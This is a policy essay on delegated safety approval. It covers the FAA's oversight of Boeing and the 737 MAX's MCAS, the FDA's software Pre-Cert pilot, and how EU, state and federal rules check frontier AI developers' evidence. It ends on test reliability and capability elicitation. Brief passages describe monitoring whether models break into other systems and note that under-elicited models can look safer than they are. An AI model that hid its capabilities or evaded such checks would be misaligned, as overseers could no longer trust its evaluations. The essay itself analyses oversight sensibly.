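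Regulators also have to take into account the failed trials they see. The FDA has traditionally asked for two positive trials. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of a positive result in each trial, its chance of two positives in two trials is about one in 1,600. If the company runs ten trials, the chance of at least two positives rises to about one in 40.

Most animal studies have no equivalent of a trial register. But since March 2021, the EU has required companies seeking approval for pesticides and certain food products to notify its food safety authority of each supporting study before it starts. The laboratory must also notify the authority. If the company later leaves out an unwelcome study, the authority can find it in the laboratory's notification and ask for an explanation.

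## Approval delegated to companies in aviation and medical software

Under the laboratory rules, a company's quality staff check its studies, but a government reviewer decides whether the results are good enough. Under delegated approval, company employees make some of those decisions on the regulator's behalf, so the regulator relies on the company's judgment as well as its evidence.

US aviation regulators have delegated approval work for decades. The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) describes how the agency's predecessor began appointing private individuals in the 1940s to examine pilots, inspect aircraft and approve engineering work. In the 1950s, as the industry grew faster than the agency's staff, the agency began delegating to companies too.

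### How the FAA delegates

The current scheme, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), dates from 2005. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the FAA may authorize a company that meets its requirements if there is a need to delegate the work. The company sets up an internal ODA unit and writes a manual that covers, among other things, how it appoints and trains the unit's members. The company pays them, but they answer to the FAA when they do delegated work, as the law firm Adams and Reese explains in *Organization Designation Authorization*.

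The FAA's *Delegated Organizations* says that these companies typically carry out functions they would otherwise ask the agency to perform. For example, a unit member might find that a new hydraulic pump meets the rules. For a new design, the FAA reviews the company's data and the unit's work, and issues a type certificate only if it agrees with the unit's conclusions. Once the design is certified, a manufacturer's unit may also check that each new aircraft matches it and is safe to fly.

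The FAA was supposed to delegate low-risk and well-understood items and keep the safety-critical or novel ones, but in practice companies do most of the certification work. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation, and it includes findings from other official reviews.

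One of those, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which the FAA commissioned, counted 45 people in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing. Only 24 were engineers, six of them senior. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, more than 60 for every engineer in the FAA office. The Transportation Department's inspector general had warned in 2015 that the FAA's oversight of such units often turned up minor issues such as paperwork errors.

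There is still a good case for delegation. The company's engineers usually know the product best, and the FAA would need far more staff to replace them. US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when companies were making most of the compliance findings. But that record mostly reflects older designs, so it is weaker evidence of how well delegation works for new ones.

Before the 2005 ODA scheme, the FAA appointed individual engineers, many of them company employees, and each had a contact at the agency. Under ODA, Boeing appointed and managed its own unit members with little FAA involvement, because the company had long experience of delegated work. Boeing managers and advisers passed questions to the agency, which spared FAA specialists many inquiries but made it harder for a worried engineer to reach them.

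### MCAS

In 2011 Boeing decided to fit its 737 with larger, more efficient engines to compete with a new Airbus. The engines had to sit further forward and higher, which changed how the aircraft handled. When the nose was already high, engine thrust could push it higher. In a steep, high-speed turn, pilots also felt the control column slacken, although the rules required a smooth increase in force.

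Boeing's remedy was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the wing met the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors on the sides of the fuselage to measure this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

Boeing's engineers considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. In a simulator test in 2012, one of the company's pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing kept relying on pilots to correct a malfunction and did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer FAA scrutiny.

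In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to the existing speed trim system. According to the minutes, emphasising a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact". A unit member agreed to the plan. Boeing later told the committee in a letter that the team had only decided to keep the name MCAS, but it left out the part of the record about what to tell outsiders.

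Training mattered because Boeing's contract with Southwest Airlines required it to take at least $1 million off the price of each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had firm orders for 200.

By March 2016, Boeing needed to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall, so it gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speeds. The change needed a new safety analysis, but Boeing did not reassess what would happen if one or more parts failed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the redesign. He later told committee staff that he had not known that MCAS relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond.

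Within hours of the redesign's approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

In 2015 a Boeing unit member asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 a unit member raised the risk from false sensor readings, as well as a test pilot's trouble trimming the aircraft because MCAS kept activating. Colleagues decided that the aircraft violated no real requirement and made minor adjustments. Nobody passed the concerns to the FAA, which certified the aircraft in March 2017.

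On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered MCAS more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight on March 10, 2019, killing 157.

### Whether delegation was to blame

Boeing made several errors in its safety assessment that it could also have made under a regulator that delegated nothing. It assumed that pilots would react quickly, did not deal properly with repeated activation, and did not redo the assessment after the redesign. An applicant has to show that its aircraft meets the rules whether or not its staff also make the official findings.

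Delegation removed some of the people who might have caught the problems with MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX. The FAA at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review but later handed them to the Boeing unit that did approvals on its behalf. It had delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification tasks (about a third) in 2013, and 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that FAA specialists who knew the details would probably have seen that MCAS could overpower the other flight controls.

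That seems plausible, but keeping the documents might not have been enough. The four-second assumption came from federal guidance, so an FAA engineer could have accepted it too. After a battery fire on a Boeing 787 in 2013, accident investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of such a fire, and that the FAA had missed this in its own review. In other cases, FAA managers overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour.

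At least four of Boeing's unit members knew about the 10-second response, and the committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA. This is stronger evidence against delegation. Pressure is one possible reason for their silence. In an internal Boeing survey in November 2016, 39% of the unit members who replied perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Less than a year earlier, a settlement with the FAA had barred the unit's two most senior people from advocating for Boeing.

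However, the survey doesn't show that pressure caused the silence about MCAS. The unit member who raised concerns in 2016 did so openly with colleagues. No rule required unit members to pass such concerns to the FAA, and they may have thought their job was only to check compliance. Boeing and the FAA both suggested afterwards that the aircraft's certification had complied with the regulations. If so, a completely independent checker could also have approved the aircraft.

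Unit members had less excuse over the AOA Disagree alert, because checking that it worked took no difficult judgment about how pilots would behave. The alert was meant to tell pilots when the two angle sensors gave different readings, but it did not work on more than 80% of the new aircraft. Boeing reported the fault to its software supplier in August 2017. A unit member accepted a plan to leave the repair until 2020, and Boeing went on delivering aircraft without telling the FAA or its customers about the fault. The FAA's acting head later said that safety rules did not require the alert, but that every aircraft had to have a working one because it was part of the approved design.

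The FAA let Boeing run its own approval unit because of the company's long experience, but that experience was of little help in judging MCAS, a system that could repeatedly push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Boeing also presented MCAS as part of an old system, which made the new aircraft look more like the old one than it was.

### The 2020 law and Boeing's powers since

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which restored the FAA's say in who does the delegated work. Under the U.S. Code's *Approval of organization designation authorization unit members*, the FAA has this say over people whom aircraft and engine designers have selected since January 2022. The act also ordered an expert review of how airliner manufacturers use their ODA units.

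Other parts of the act address what the FAA did not know about MCAS. Airliner manufacturers must tell the agency about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. For critical systems, the FAA must generally check assumptions about human behavior before it delegates the safety findings. These duties seem more useful than the power to approve appointments, because even a conscientious unit member may see no reason to report something the rules allow. In 2024 Congress added ethics training for unit members, who still work for the company whose products they approve.

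The FAA still prefers to delegate approval to organisations rather than individuals. The trade association NATA reports in *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025) that the agency's latest order will eventually reduce the number of individual designees, because organisations are more efficient to manage. This does reduce the agency's workload, but efficiency was also an argument for the arrangement that kept Boeing's engineers at a distance from the FAA.

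The FAA's recent decision on Boeing concerns the checks on each finished aircraft, not the approval of new designs. In *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, Funk (2026) reports that the FAA took full control of these checks for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production problems. From September 2025, Boeing and FAA inspectors did the checks in alternate weeks. On July 17, 2026, the FAA announced that Boeing could take over the checks on all new aircraft of both types the following week, because the two sets of inspectors had been making similar findings. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) describes the decision as the result of an eight-month safety review.

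Having the FAA and Boeing take turns inspecting aircraft was a sensible way to test Boeing before trusting it again, but it could reveal only large differences between their inspectors. Suppose each side checked 200 aircraft, and one in 100 had a serious fault. If FAA inspectors caught every fault and Boeing's caught half, the FAA would find about two and Boeing about one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Boeing's inspectors also knew that the agency was comparing them. Having both teams separately inspect some of the same aircraft would have been more informative.

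FAA inspectors will stay in Boeing's factories, and the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, said they could now concentrate on finding defects earlier in production. That may be a better use of their time than a final check, because by then finished panels hide many faults.

### Precertifying software companies

Medical software can change every few weeks, while the FDA's system for approving devices dates from 1976. In July 2017 the agency launched a pilot to see whether it could assess a company once and then review each of its products more lightly. The pilot covered software that is itself a medical device, such as an app that analyses heart rhythms.

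The FDA's Pre-Cert plan had four parts, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*. The FDA would appraise a company's quality and organisation, decide whether a product needed review before sale, carry out a shorter review if it did, and monitor the product's performance in use. Unlike the members of Boeing's unit, the company's staff would not make findings for the regulator. But for some products, the FDA's appraisal of the company might replace review before sale.

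Suppose 10 in every 100 products from an ordinary company are unsafe, and a review catches eight of them, so two reach the market. If an excellent company makes only two unsafe products in 100, the FDA could skip the review and get the same result. But if one in four of the companies rated excellent is actually ordinary, about four unsafe products in 100 would reach the market. The scheme therefore depends on how accurately the FDA can identify excellent companies.

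The FDA enrolled nine companies in its software precertification pilot, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Samsung. It stopped at nine partly because US law requires agencies to get extra clearance before collecting the same information from ten or more companies. Its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), describes two kinds of test.

In the first, FDA staff returned to applications they had already reviewed and tried substituting a summary of the company's appraisal for some of the usual software documents. The summary worked best as either a brief statement that the company was precertified, with no further review of the point, or a detailed report for reviewers to examine. Medium-length summaries raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal themselves. A reviewer can accept a colleague's judgment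 or check the reasons for it, and a medium-length summary helps little with either.

In the second kind of test, volunteer companies applied for approval of new products in the ordinary way, and the FDA compared its review with a mock review based on the appraisal. The FDA did not use the mock review to decide whether a product could reach the market. Few products were available, and the FDA concluded that this was not the best way to test the idea. Its report gives no figures for how often the two reviews agreed.

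The appraisals were too vague to support decisions. The FDA had not set criteria in advance because it wanted to learn from the companies first. It then identified 250 possible measures of performance, in categories such as complaints, defects and security. Some are easy to misread, since a company may get few complaints either because its software is good or because users cannot find the complaints form.

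The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022, mainly for legal reasons. It had limited formal trials to an approval route for new types of device, which sets conditions that similar devices must also meet. Any special conditions for a pilot company would therefore have applied to competitors that had never been appraised. The agency also could not make participants provide more information than existing law required. The companies volunteered a good deal, but in forms that were hard to compare. McCarty (2022) notes in *FDA's pre-cert pilot for SaMD falters over lack of statutory authority* that the agency acknowledged its lack of legal powers had compromised the pilot.

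New powers alone would not have been enough, because the FDA found that appraising a company could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. Such reviews were particularly valuable for novel or higher-risk devices. The FDA could not yet identify even the low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. Its report does not compare the appraisals with later recalls or injuries, which would be the most direct check on whether they identified safer companies. The nine companies that volunteered would have been too few for a convincing comparison.

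The FDA still thought that appraisals could shorten reviews. A company may test its code and track its bugs in much the same way for every product, so reviewers need not read about those methods each time. They could instead check whether an app recognises a dangerous heart rhythm, which they cannot learn by visiting the company's offices.

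## What AI developers have asked for and what the rules now accept

In August 2025, OpenAI asked California to rely on arrangements that AI developers had made with other governments. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, made the request in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). He asked the state to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state rules if the developer signed a parallel set of rules, such as the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, or entered into a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had already committed to work with one such agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for capabilities relevant to national security.

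Under OpenAI's proposal, California would have relied on another authority to collect and judge the evidence, rather than accepting the company's own test results itself. Under a CAISI agreement, government scientists test the model themselves, so some of the evidence would have been external. Under the Code, the evidence would have come from both company and outside tests.

Governments often rely on each other like this. OECD countries accept laboratory studies from one another's inspected laboratories, but each country still decides for itself whether a chemical is safe. OpenAI's proposal would have had California treat a developer as compliant as soon as it signed the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, before any testing. Under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with EU law, so California would have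 given more weight to a signature than the EU does. OpenAI would have qualified immediately, since it had announced the week before its letter that it would sign the Code. OpenAI's (2025) summary of the letter, published the next day, described the Code as one "which we also signed".

Lehane argued that companies would otherwise face duplicate and inconsistent requirements. He said national bodies could carry out tests "that a state simply cannot do", because the work requires sensitive information and security expertise. He also argued that Chinese competitors would probably ignore state laws and benefit from the burden on American companies. He wanted exemptions for start-ups too, though these have no bearing on how California should treat OpenAI.

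The point about expertise is a good one, since few state officials could judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. But that is a reason for California to ask for the results of federal tests, and under the letter's proposal it would have accepted the existence of an agreement instead. Federal tests would also have covered only some of the state's concerns, since a test of a model's hacking skills doesn't measure whether the company protects employees who report a danger.

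Seven weeks after the letter, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their own safety documents regardless of what they have signed elsewhere. Illinois later took up a narrow version of OpenAI's idea. The engrossed bill, a late version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires state officials to name federal rules on reporting serious incidents that are equivalent to the state's own or stricter, presumably so that companies don't have to report everything twice. This is a sounder basis for recognition because officials have to compare what the two sets of rules require.

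### Objections to outside evaluators

*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, dealt more directly with who does the testing. An early version of the Code would have required developers to give external evaluators time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access to their models on request. The paper objected that this went far beyond existing practice, in which companies give selected assessors access under strict security and confidentiality rules. It called for the Code to recognise other kinds of outside scrutiny after release, such as independent research and bug bounties (payments to people who find faults).

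The paper's other complaints help explain this one. It argued that detailed documentation could expose trade secrets or dangerous information, that prescriptive rules might lock in poor methods because methods were still changing quickly, and that frequent reports on whether a company was following its own safety framework would take engineers away from safety work.

Secrecy and security are real concerns, since anyone who stole a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) would have the model. These concerns mostly justify controlling how evaluators get access. The final Code allows evaluators to work on the company's premises or on hardware that the company supplies.

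The argument that testing methods are immature also applies to a company's own tests. It is a good reason not to write one particular test into law, but a second team with different ideas is more useful when nobody yet knows how to measure a danger well.

Waiting until after release is the weakest part of the proposal. If a bug bounty finds a fault in a chatbot, the company can fix it overnight. The bounty helps much less if the company has published the model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

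The final Code kept external evaluation before release, with exemptions. It calls for evaluators to have "adequate" access, and they must have security procedures and agree to protect confidential information. The paper had objected to assessing the safety framework every six months, and the final interval is 12 months unless something important changes sooner.

### OpenAI's change of position

By September 2026, OpenAI was asking for more outside checks. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national rules with common tests and independent assessment. He also endorsed several California bills, including SB 813, which would set up a process for designating organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405, which would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence. OpenAI also supported independent audits in Illinois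 and in a bill under consideration in Massachusetts.

Lehane acknowledged that the company had not endorsed some of these bills before, and said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in capabilities. He wrote that "frontier laboratories largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks", and presented independent verification as part of the remedy.

OpenAI's position has changed, but less than it first appears. It still prefers technical assessments to happen at federal level, under one set of standards for assessors' qualifications and access to sensitive information. In 2025 it wanted federal arrangements to exempt companies from state rules. It now wants states to act until Congress does, and hopes Congress will eventually adopt what the state rules have in common.

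The four California bills had also already passed the legislature, so OpenAI gave up less by endorsing them than it would have while legislators were still deciding what to put in them. Its support could still influence whether the governor signed. A better test will be whether OpenAI supports strict terms while Congress is drafting its own law. Lehane wrote that several serious proposals were taking shape in Congress and that the company expected to back any that materially raised safety standards.

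Large companies sometimes welcome regulation because smaller rivals can't afford it. There is less reason to suspect that motive in OpenAI's proposal because the requirements would apply only to a handful of well-funded frontier laboratories.

### What each set of rules asks for

The largest developers now face several sets of rules, some binding and some voluntary.

| Rules | Legal force | What the developer provides | Outside check |
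|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way of complying with a binding law | Test results and a written justification | External evaluators test the model, with two exemptions |
| California SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | Published safety framework and summaries of assessments | No independent audit |
| New York RAISE Act | Law from January 2027 | Published safety framework | No independent audit |
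| Illinois SB 315 | Law from January 2027 | Much the same as California | Annual compliance audit from 2028 |
| Federal testing framework | Voluntary | Access to new models | Government evaluators test the model |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls | Auditor hired by the company |

None of these rules works like the approval of a drug or an aircraft. In the EU and California, for example, the developer assesses the risk and decides whether to release the model, though it must tell the authorities or the public how it reached that decision. The developer also decides how capable a model can be before it needs stronger safeguards, whereas the nuclear regulator sets a fixed limit of 2,200°F on the temperature of fuel cladding.

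### External evaluation under the EU Code

The EU's AI Act puts special duties on developers of models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The Code gives these developers a way to meet those duties. The independent experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter wrote that they had assumed the chapter would cover only about five to 15 companies. Their statement appears with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

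Before releasing a model, a developer that follows the Code sends a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation, so it resembles a safety case. It must also include all test results relevant to understanding the risks and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more samples. Random sampling helps stop the developer from choosing only the answers that make the model look safe.

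Appendix 3.5 of the Code also requires testing by independent external evaluators. They must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, which would presumably rule out a small firm that earned most of its income from one AI company. They should get the same sort of access as the developer's own testers, including, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safety restrictions. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

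Under the Code, a developer can skip external evaluation in two situations. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the safe reference model, under the conditions set out in Appendix 2.

The reference model must either have gone through the Code's full risk assessment, with the report delivered to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The developer must know enough about how the model works, which the Code assumes if the developer made it. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

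The new model then has to pass three checks against the reference model:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer can disregard a minor increase if it adds no material risk.
- No known difference in design, capabilities or safeguards could foreseeably increase the risk materially.

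The exemption applies to one risk at a time. Suppose a company has fully assessed Model A and now wants to sell Model B, a cheaper version. The scores below are invented.

| Benchmark | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking 1 | 62 | 60 |
| Hacking 2 | 48 | 48 |
| Hacking 3 | 55 | 51 |
| Biology 1 | 40 | 39 |
| Biology 2 | 37 | 45 |
| Biology 3 | 52 | 50 |

If the other conditions hold, the company can skip external evaluation for hacking, but not for biological weapons unless it can show that the eight-point rise on the second biology benchmark adds no material risk. Now suppose the company plans to let anyone download Model B, whereas customers could use Model A only through the company's servers. Criminals could remove Model B's safeguards and run it privately. Because that is a materially different way to cause harm, the exemption for hacking should fail too, even though Model B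 scores no higher on hacking.

### How much room the first exemption leaves

A lot depends on what counts as a negligible margin. If Model B were exactly as capable as Model A, it would still score higher by chance about half the time on any one benchmark. The chance that it scored no higher on any of the three hacking benchmarks would be only about one in eight (ignoring ties), so a rule with no margin would deny the exemption to most models that deserved it.

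A generous margin can instead let a more capable model pass. If each benchmark has 200 questions and the models answer about half of them correctly, the difference between their scores has a standard error of roughly 5 points. If the company treats 5 points as negligible, a model that is truly 5 points better would pass each benchmark about half the time. With 5,000 questions, the standard error falls to about 1 point, and the company could use a much narrower margin. Under the Code, companies are to allow for such uncertainty with a sufficiently wide safety margin, but the company decides how wide and has to justify the exemption in its report to the AI Office.

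Small increases could also add up. If each of five models were 2 points better than the one before, the last would be 10 points better than the original, even though no single step looked important. The FAA avoids this with aircraft seats by not letting companies validate one computer model against another. The Code requires a reference model released since July 2025 to have gone through the full assessment, which seems to rule out using a model whose developer skipped the external part. The AI Office should hold companies to that reading.

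Another concession is that older models can serve as reference models without a full assessment, though this matters less now. The chairs of the drafting groups named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the most advanced models on the market in July 2025. A new frontier model will score well above these on most relevant benchmarks, so its developer can't claim that it is similar to them. The exemption should mainly help companies that release smaller or slightly altered versions of models they have already assessed, much as an aircraft maker can avoid new structural tests for a design that closely copies one already tested.

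That is reasonable, but the exemption also applies after release. A developer normally has to give outside evaluators free access to a model once it is on the market, but not if the model counts as similarly safe. Outsiders are therefore less likely to discover an error in the developer's comparison. If the reference model later turns out to be dangerous, the developer has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment that it skipped.

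### When no evaluator is available

The second exemption applies when a developer looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. The developer must start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If it still has no evaluator, it can rely on its own tests, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

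Suppose a company rates its models' risk on its own scale and will not release any model rated above 80. Its staff rate the new model at 70. The company advertises for external evaluators, but one applicant has no secure premises and another refuses its confidentiality terms. The company can then proceed without an external evaluation. The Code does not set how many points to add to the rating for the missing evaluation. If the company adds 15, the rating becomes 85 and it must add safeguards before release. If it adds 5, the rating becomes 75 and it can release the model as it is.

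Some exemption was probably unavoidable, because few organisations have both the expertise and the security to test models for biological weapons risks. Without it, a shortage of evaluators could have kept every new model out of Europe. But a company that would prefer to avoid outside testing can make it harder to find an evaluator, for instance through its confidentiality terms. It would be better for the AI Office to keep a list of qualified evaluators, so that a company had to explain why none of them was suitable.

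This approach depends on AI Office staff reading the justifications carefully. In 2025 the chairs thought the office needed to grow substantially, to 100 people in its AI safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. They pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute, which pays technical staff well above normal government rates and has recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### California, New York and Illinois

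In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a much stricter California bill. According to the California State Assembly, it would have required risk assessments before release, subject to third-party audits, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. A California legislative committee analysis describes its successor, SB 53, as taking "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

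The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies its main duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

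By the time it releases a new model, the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state to what extent outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in the system card, the technical report that many developers already publish with a model. The company could lawfully report that it used no outside evaluators, as long as this was true and consistent with its framework.

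California therefore accepts a developer's internal evidence in summary form, and the state doesn't have to review it before release. The main safeguard is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This should deter outright lies, but it does less to prevent selective reporting, because the company only has to summarise the assessments it carried out under its own framework. It might leave out a worrying result from a test outside that framework, though a court could find the summary misleading without it.

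The law lets the public check a company's reports against its published framework. If a company promised in its framework to test every new model for hacking skills, and then published a report without such a test, the omission would be easy to spot. The legislature found that before SB 53, companies published frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported enough for the public to rely on.

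New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that neither New York nor California requires independent audits.

Illinois went further in July 2026, enacting a law that requires audits. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits begin on January 1, 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

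The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including the unredacted versions of published documents. To protect its secrets, the developer can require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and restrict note-taking. These terms, in the engrossed bill, address most of the German paper's concerns about secrecy while still letting outsiders in. The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days, with redactions.

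However, this is a compliance audit, and the auditor doesn't have to test a model. Suppose a company's framework classifies a model as dangerous if it completes 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and its latest model completes 45%. The auditor can confirm that the company ran the test, recorded the result accurately and published a fair summary. If 30% would have been a safer limit, the audit wouldn't necessarily show that. Similarly, an inspector can confirm that an animal laboratory followed its protocol without finding out that the protocol called for too few rats.

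An annual audit may also come months after a model's release, but it could still expose a company that ignored its own rules. California and New York cannot count on such a company being exposed. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These sums are small for companies of this size, so bad publicity may matter more than the fine.

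### Federal tests with unpublished methods

The federal government has moved from asking for developers' results to running its own tests. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to share safety test results with the government, but President Trump scrapped it on his first day back in office (CGTN, 2026). In May 2026, Trump's officials announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the government evaluate new models before release. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) calls this a shift in policy, though the agreements built on ones from the Biden years. According to an earlier CGTN report (2026), the immediate cause was Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding security flaws that the company declined to release it publicly.

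In June, Trump ordered officials to complete a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models by August 1. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that they finished on time and that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way. In August, Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that the White House had since briefed selected companies but would not release the text.

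These are external tests, so they avoid the main weakness of the state laws. But a prescribed test, such as the crash test for an aircraft seat, has a published method and pass mark, so outsiders can argue about whether it is strict enough. Nobody outside the briefings can do that with these tests. Semafor also pointed out that companies without a briefing could struggle to decide whether to take part.

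The government has good reason to keep the exact questions secret, because a developer could train its model to answer them. It could still publish the dangers it tests for and the results that would worry it. In EU car testing, manufacturers similarly know the permitted range of test conditions but not which value the tester will choose.

The reviews are officially voluntary, but companies may feel they have little choice, because in June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. A developer that thinks its model is safe also has no published standard it can use to challenge the government's conclusion.

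### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026 ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives all their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

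Laboratory regulators in the 1970s similarly wanted a separate unit inside each company to check the work, but they could also enter a laboratory and reject its studies. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called the accord only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). But Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, who did not sign it, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law later.

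In early December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will implement technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

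A company could keep its promise by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31, even if the auditor had not yet examined anything. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. Under the accord, auditors are to judge a company's controls, which may but need not involve testing a model.

The accord is still more specific than the promises that seven AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Those companies promised security testing "carried out in part by independent experts", but O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that they had not specified who would audit the technology or hold them to account. Under the accord, companies have at least agreed that each will have an auditor, and when.

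California's SB 53 might make the new promises partly enforceable, because it forbids developers to make materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company is free to ignore the accord, but the state could sue it if it announced that an auditor had found its controls effective when the auditor had found them ineffective.

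## How far test results for AI models can be relied on

A company can report its test results accurately and still mislead people if the tests don't predict how a model behaves in use. Banks backtest their risk models, and Airbus checked its wing calculations by bending a wing until it cracked. AI developers and outside evaluators can now make a few similar comparisons between predicted and actual behavior, and several show large gaps.

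Some AI tests measure what a model can do, such as how many hacking tasks it completes. Others measure what it tends to do, such as whether it breaks a rule to finish a task. A model can look safer than it is on the first kind of test if the testers didn't try hard to get its best performance.

### Drawing out what a model can do

Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability. Testers may give the model tools, better instructions, more time to reason or several attempts at each task. They may also train it further on similar tasks. Some use a version that doesn't refuse requests, because a model that refuses every question about biological weapons will score zero even if it could have answered them correctly.

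Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing each hacking task in a set, and its developer treats 50% as the danger level. With one attempt per task, the model scores about 10%, well below that level. With 12 attempts, its chance of completing a task at least once is 1 − 0.9¹², so it scores about 72% and is well above the danger level. Twelve attempts is not excessive, since a criminal could try hundreds of times.

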